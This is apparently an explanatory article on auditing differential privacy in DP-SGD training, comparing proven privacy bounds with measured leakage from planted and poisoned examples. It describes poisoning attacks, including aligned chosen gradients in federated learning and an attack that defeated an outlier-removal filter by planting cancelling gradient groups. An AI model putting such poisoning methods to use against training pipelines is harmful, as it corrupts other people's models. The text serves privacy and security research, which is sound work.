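The researchers wrote that differential privacy seems to provide "a stronger defense than predicted by theory". They suggested two explanations: the bound ignores how the particular learner works, and their attack may not have been good enough.

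### Why attacks might fall short of the bound

The bound has to hold for every procedure with a given ε, including the noisy count that reaches it exactly. Training a neural network differs from counting because later steps may undo the effect of earlier ones. For example, if poisoned examples push the model towards labelling a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, clean photographs of stop signs may later push it back. A proof based only on ε can't account for this.

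The usual accounting for DP-SGD covers every intermediate version of the model, although a poisoning attacker normally cares only about the final one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that developers can often compute all the gradients themselves and keep the intermediate versions secret. That secrecy could make attacks harder in practice, even if it does not lead to a better proof.

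Real poisons are also unlikely to all push the model in the worst direction at full strength, because an attacker who supplies images or text controls the gradients only indirectly, and those gradients change as the model learns.

The remaining explanation is that researchers have not found the best attacks. A failed attack looks the same whether the model is robust or the attacker was unskilled, so more failures of the same kind of attack add little evidence of robustness.

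### Measuring privacy with planted examples

Privacy auditing helps separate these explanations. An auditor plants an example in the training data and tests how reliably they can detect its presence from the trained model. The simplest method is to train many models with the example and many without it, then look for an outcome that is much more common in one group. If the outcome has probability p₁ with the example and p₀ without it, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln(p₁/p₀).

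Suppose an auditor trains 500 models of each kind and finds a test that separates them perfectly. At 99% confidence, p₁ is at least 98.95% and p₀ is at most 1.05%, so ε is at least 4.54. This is the highest lower bound on ε that the method can give with 1,000 models.

An audit gives a lower limit on ε and a privacy proof gives an upper limit, so the true value lies between them. A high audit result proves that the model reveals a lot about the planted example, but a low result does not rule out that a different example or test would reveal more.

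Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, introduced poisoning to privacy auditing. They planted one, two, four or eight identical poisoned examples and compared the probability of an outcome with the poison (p₁) and without it (p₀). Under group privacy, changing k examples can multiply a probability by at most e^(kε), so they divided ln(p₁/p₀) by k to get a lower bound on ε.

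The audit began with an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of pictures of clothing. Training clipped the gradients but added no noise, so there was no privacy guarantee. Even so, the audit found an ε of at most 0.11. Ordinary backdoors rely on large gradients, which clipping shrinks.

They then designed an attack for clipped training. It uses the direction in which the clean data varies least, so that even a small effect from the poisoned data is easier to detect. With clipping alone and the same starting parameters in every run, this attack perfectly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones and reached the maximum of 4.54. Testing only the ordinary backdoor would have made clipping look like a strong defence.

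Noise reduced the effect. In a small network with a proven ε of 4 and fixed starting parameters, the audit measured an ε of 0.71 to 0.89, depending on the clipping limit. With ordinary random starting parameters, it measured 0.08 to 0.54. The standard proof holds for any fixed starting point, so the proven ε doesn't reflect any protection from this extra randomness. Across the main experiments, most proven values were less than about 12 times the measured ones.

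These values are small partly because they have been divided by k, so a low value per example can still go with a strong joint effect. If eight identical poisons give a measured ε of 0.5, together they have made some outcome e^4, or about 55, times as likely. The experiments also used at most eight poisons, far fewer than most published attacks on ordinary models have used.

### Many planted examples in one run

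Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduces an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares many examples and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess which examples were included and may skip the uncertain ones.

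With δ = 0, each of the auditor's guesses is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 98.2% for ε = 4 and 85.8% for ε = 1.8. If the auditor is right more often than a given ε allows, by more than luck could explain, the true ε must be higher.

With 1,000 planted examples, two random selections differ in about 500 places. Applying group privacy directly would therefore mean dividing the measured effect by 500, which would leave almost nothing. Steinke and colleagues avoid this division because the coin flips are independent. Even if the auditor knew the first 20 flips, the limit on guessing the 21st would still hold. The total number of correct guesses therefore can't beat the total from 1,000 separate guessing games, each with the accuracy limit for a single example.

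On CIFAR-10, this audit found an ε of at least 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of 4. The auditor could see all the intermediate versions of the model.

A poisoning attacker puts all k poisons into the data and wants them to work together, whereas an auditor includes each one at random. Suppose 100 poisons each shift some feature of the model by 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, all in the same direction. The auditor can guess correctly whether a particular poison is present only about 51% of the time. But together the poisons shift the feature by five standard deviations, so someone guessing whether a model was trained on all 100 or none would be right 99.4% of the time.

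*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows how far a one-run audit can underestimate privacy loss. In one example, a procedure outputs only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Changing any bit changes the output, so the procedure has no privacy (ε is infinite). But if all the bits are random, the output doesn't help to guess any one of them, and the audit does no better than chance.

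They call this problem interference and find that it is especially important for DP-SGD, which sums the gradients of many examples. One-run audits can also miss rare failures. If a procedure publishes its entire dataset 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, the best possible auditor guesses correctly only 50.5% of the time on average.

According to Keinan and colleagues, a one-run audit measures how well a procedure protects the average example, in a typical run, against someone who knows only part of the data. Finding little leakage therefore gives little reassurance about coordinated poisons, but finding a lot is still a concern because it shows that even single examples clearly affect the model.

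### What 500 planted examples did at ε = 10

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues published a study of the gap between proven and measured privacy. They mostly trained 400 models for each audit, half of them with the planted data. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 10, the result depended heavily on what they planted:

| Planted data | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| One mislabelled image | 0.47 |
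| One image altered to fool the model | 1.14 |
| One example built with Jagielski and colleagues' method | 2.93 |
| 500 mislabelled images, measured as a group | 3.54 |

The results for single examples differ by a factor of six, even though the training method and the guarantee are the same. An auditor who tried only the mislabelled image would have greatly underestimated what one planted example can do.

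The group result, a measured ε of 3.54, is far below the theoretical limit. Group privacy would allow an ε of 5,000 for 500 examples, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. In Gaussian DP terms, an ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a shift of about 2 standard deviations for one example, or 1,000 for 500 aligned ones. The measured ε corresponds to a shift of about 0.83 standard deviations, which could raise the probability of an outcome from 5% to about 21%.

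However, these 500 images did not represent a real attack well, because their wrong labels did not serve a common goal and many of their effects probably cancelled out. The audit also scored each model only by its highest loss on any one of the 500 images, which could miss a joint effect spread across all of them. The experiment is evidence that many bad examples can have a modest combined effect under DP-SGD, but a coordinated attacker might have a much larger effect with the same number.

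The measured values also depend on two common shortcuts. Auditors often use the same models to choose a test and to evaluate it, which favours tests that did well by luck. They also often assume that the privacy loss has exactly the form of two bell curves, which isn't always true for DP-SGD. Using 1,000 models and both shortcuts, Modi and colleagues measured an ε of 4.01 for a blank image planted in MNIST, where the proven ε was 10. Without the shortcuts, they could prove only 0.13 to 1.16, depending on how many models they set aside for choosing the test. These figures are lower because 1,000 models were too few to prove a higher value, not because the model was more private.

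### Where attacks nearly reach the limit

The bound for one example is close to exact if the attacker can choose the example's gradient and see every intermediate model. Steinke and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Milad Nasr and others found the DP-SGD analysis tight under these assumptions. Modi and colleagues report that audits have since come within about 30% of the proven ε under a range of assumptions, including some where the auditor plants an ordinary image and sees only the final model. Those audits used the shortcuts described above, so their exact values are uncertain.

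If an attacker can submit one gradient that nearly reaches the limit, DP-SGD does not prevent them from submitting k copies, which move the sum k times as far. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with σ = 3, about 50 such copies could overturn a prediction with p = 0.99.

Modi and colleagues measured a group ε of 27.26 for 500 copies of a chosen gradient, compared with 3.54 for the 500 mislabelled images. Perfect separation of 400 models gives almost exactly 27.26, so the true value could be much higher. The test shows that aligned gradients have a strong joint effect, but not how close that effect comes to the theoretical limit.

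This kind of control is unrealistic when a developer collects text or images and computes the gradients. It is realistic in federated learning, where users' devices send model updates, because the server can limit an update's length but not its direction. The group privacy bound reasonably describes what malicious users might do in such a system.

### Unproved protection and tailored attacks

None of these studies tested several hundred poisons designed together to make a DP-SGD model get a particular prediction wrong, so the evidence doesn't settle whether DP-SGD would resist such an attack.

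Some attacks have failed even where the proof guaranteed nothing. In Xie and colleagues' federated experiments at ε = 0.53, no image had a certificate against 10 malicious users, but four attacks of that size barely changed the accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sanghyun Hong and others in which DP-SGD defended well against the poisoning attacks known at the time. In Modi and colleagues' experiments at ε = 10, where group privacy gives no useful guarantee, 500 mislabelled images together had only a modest effect.

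The sceptic can reply that the attackers had not adapted to the defence. Jagielski and colleagues' own results support this. When they changed the attack, the ε they measured under clipping rose from at most 0.11 to the maximum their method could detect.

Other privacy defences have failed in the same way. HAMP, which has no formal guarantee, trains a model to be less confident and then disguises its confidence scores, to hide which examples it saw in training. A later attack used only the predicted label, checking whether it stayed correct when an image was flipped or shifted by a few pixels. When Modi and colleagues repeated this attack, it identified 28.5% of the planted training examples while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others.

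They also built their own defence, which repeatedly removes the most unusual training examples, and then tried to break it. It held up well at first. The attack that defeated HAMP identified only 0.95% of planted examples, and an image optimised to avoid removal was still removed early in training. In the main audits, the defence usually reduced the measured ε, often to almost zero.

The filter failed against an attacker who could choose gradients and knew its settings. The attacker planted 500 gradients of length 1 and another 600 of length 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the longer gradients and left the shorter ones unopposed. This made the attack stronger, raising the measured group ε from 4.43 to 27.26.

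The researchers could not reproduce this attack with real inputs because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training. That supports the optimistic view that attackers who can only supply data are much weaker than the proofs assume. But DP-SGD's formal guarantee still limited the effect of any single example, even when the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked. The extra protection against groups of examples had no formal guarantee, and it disappeared once someone designed an attack against it.
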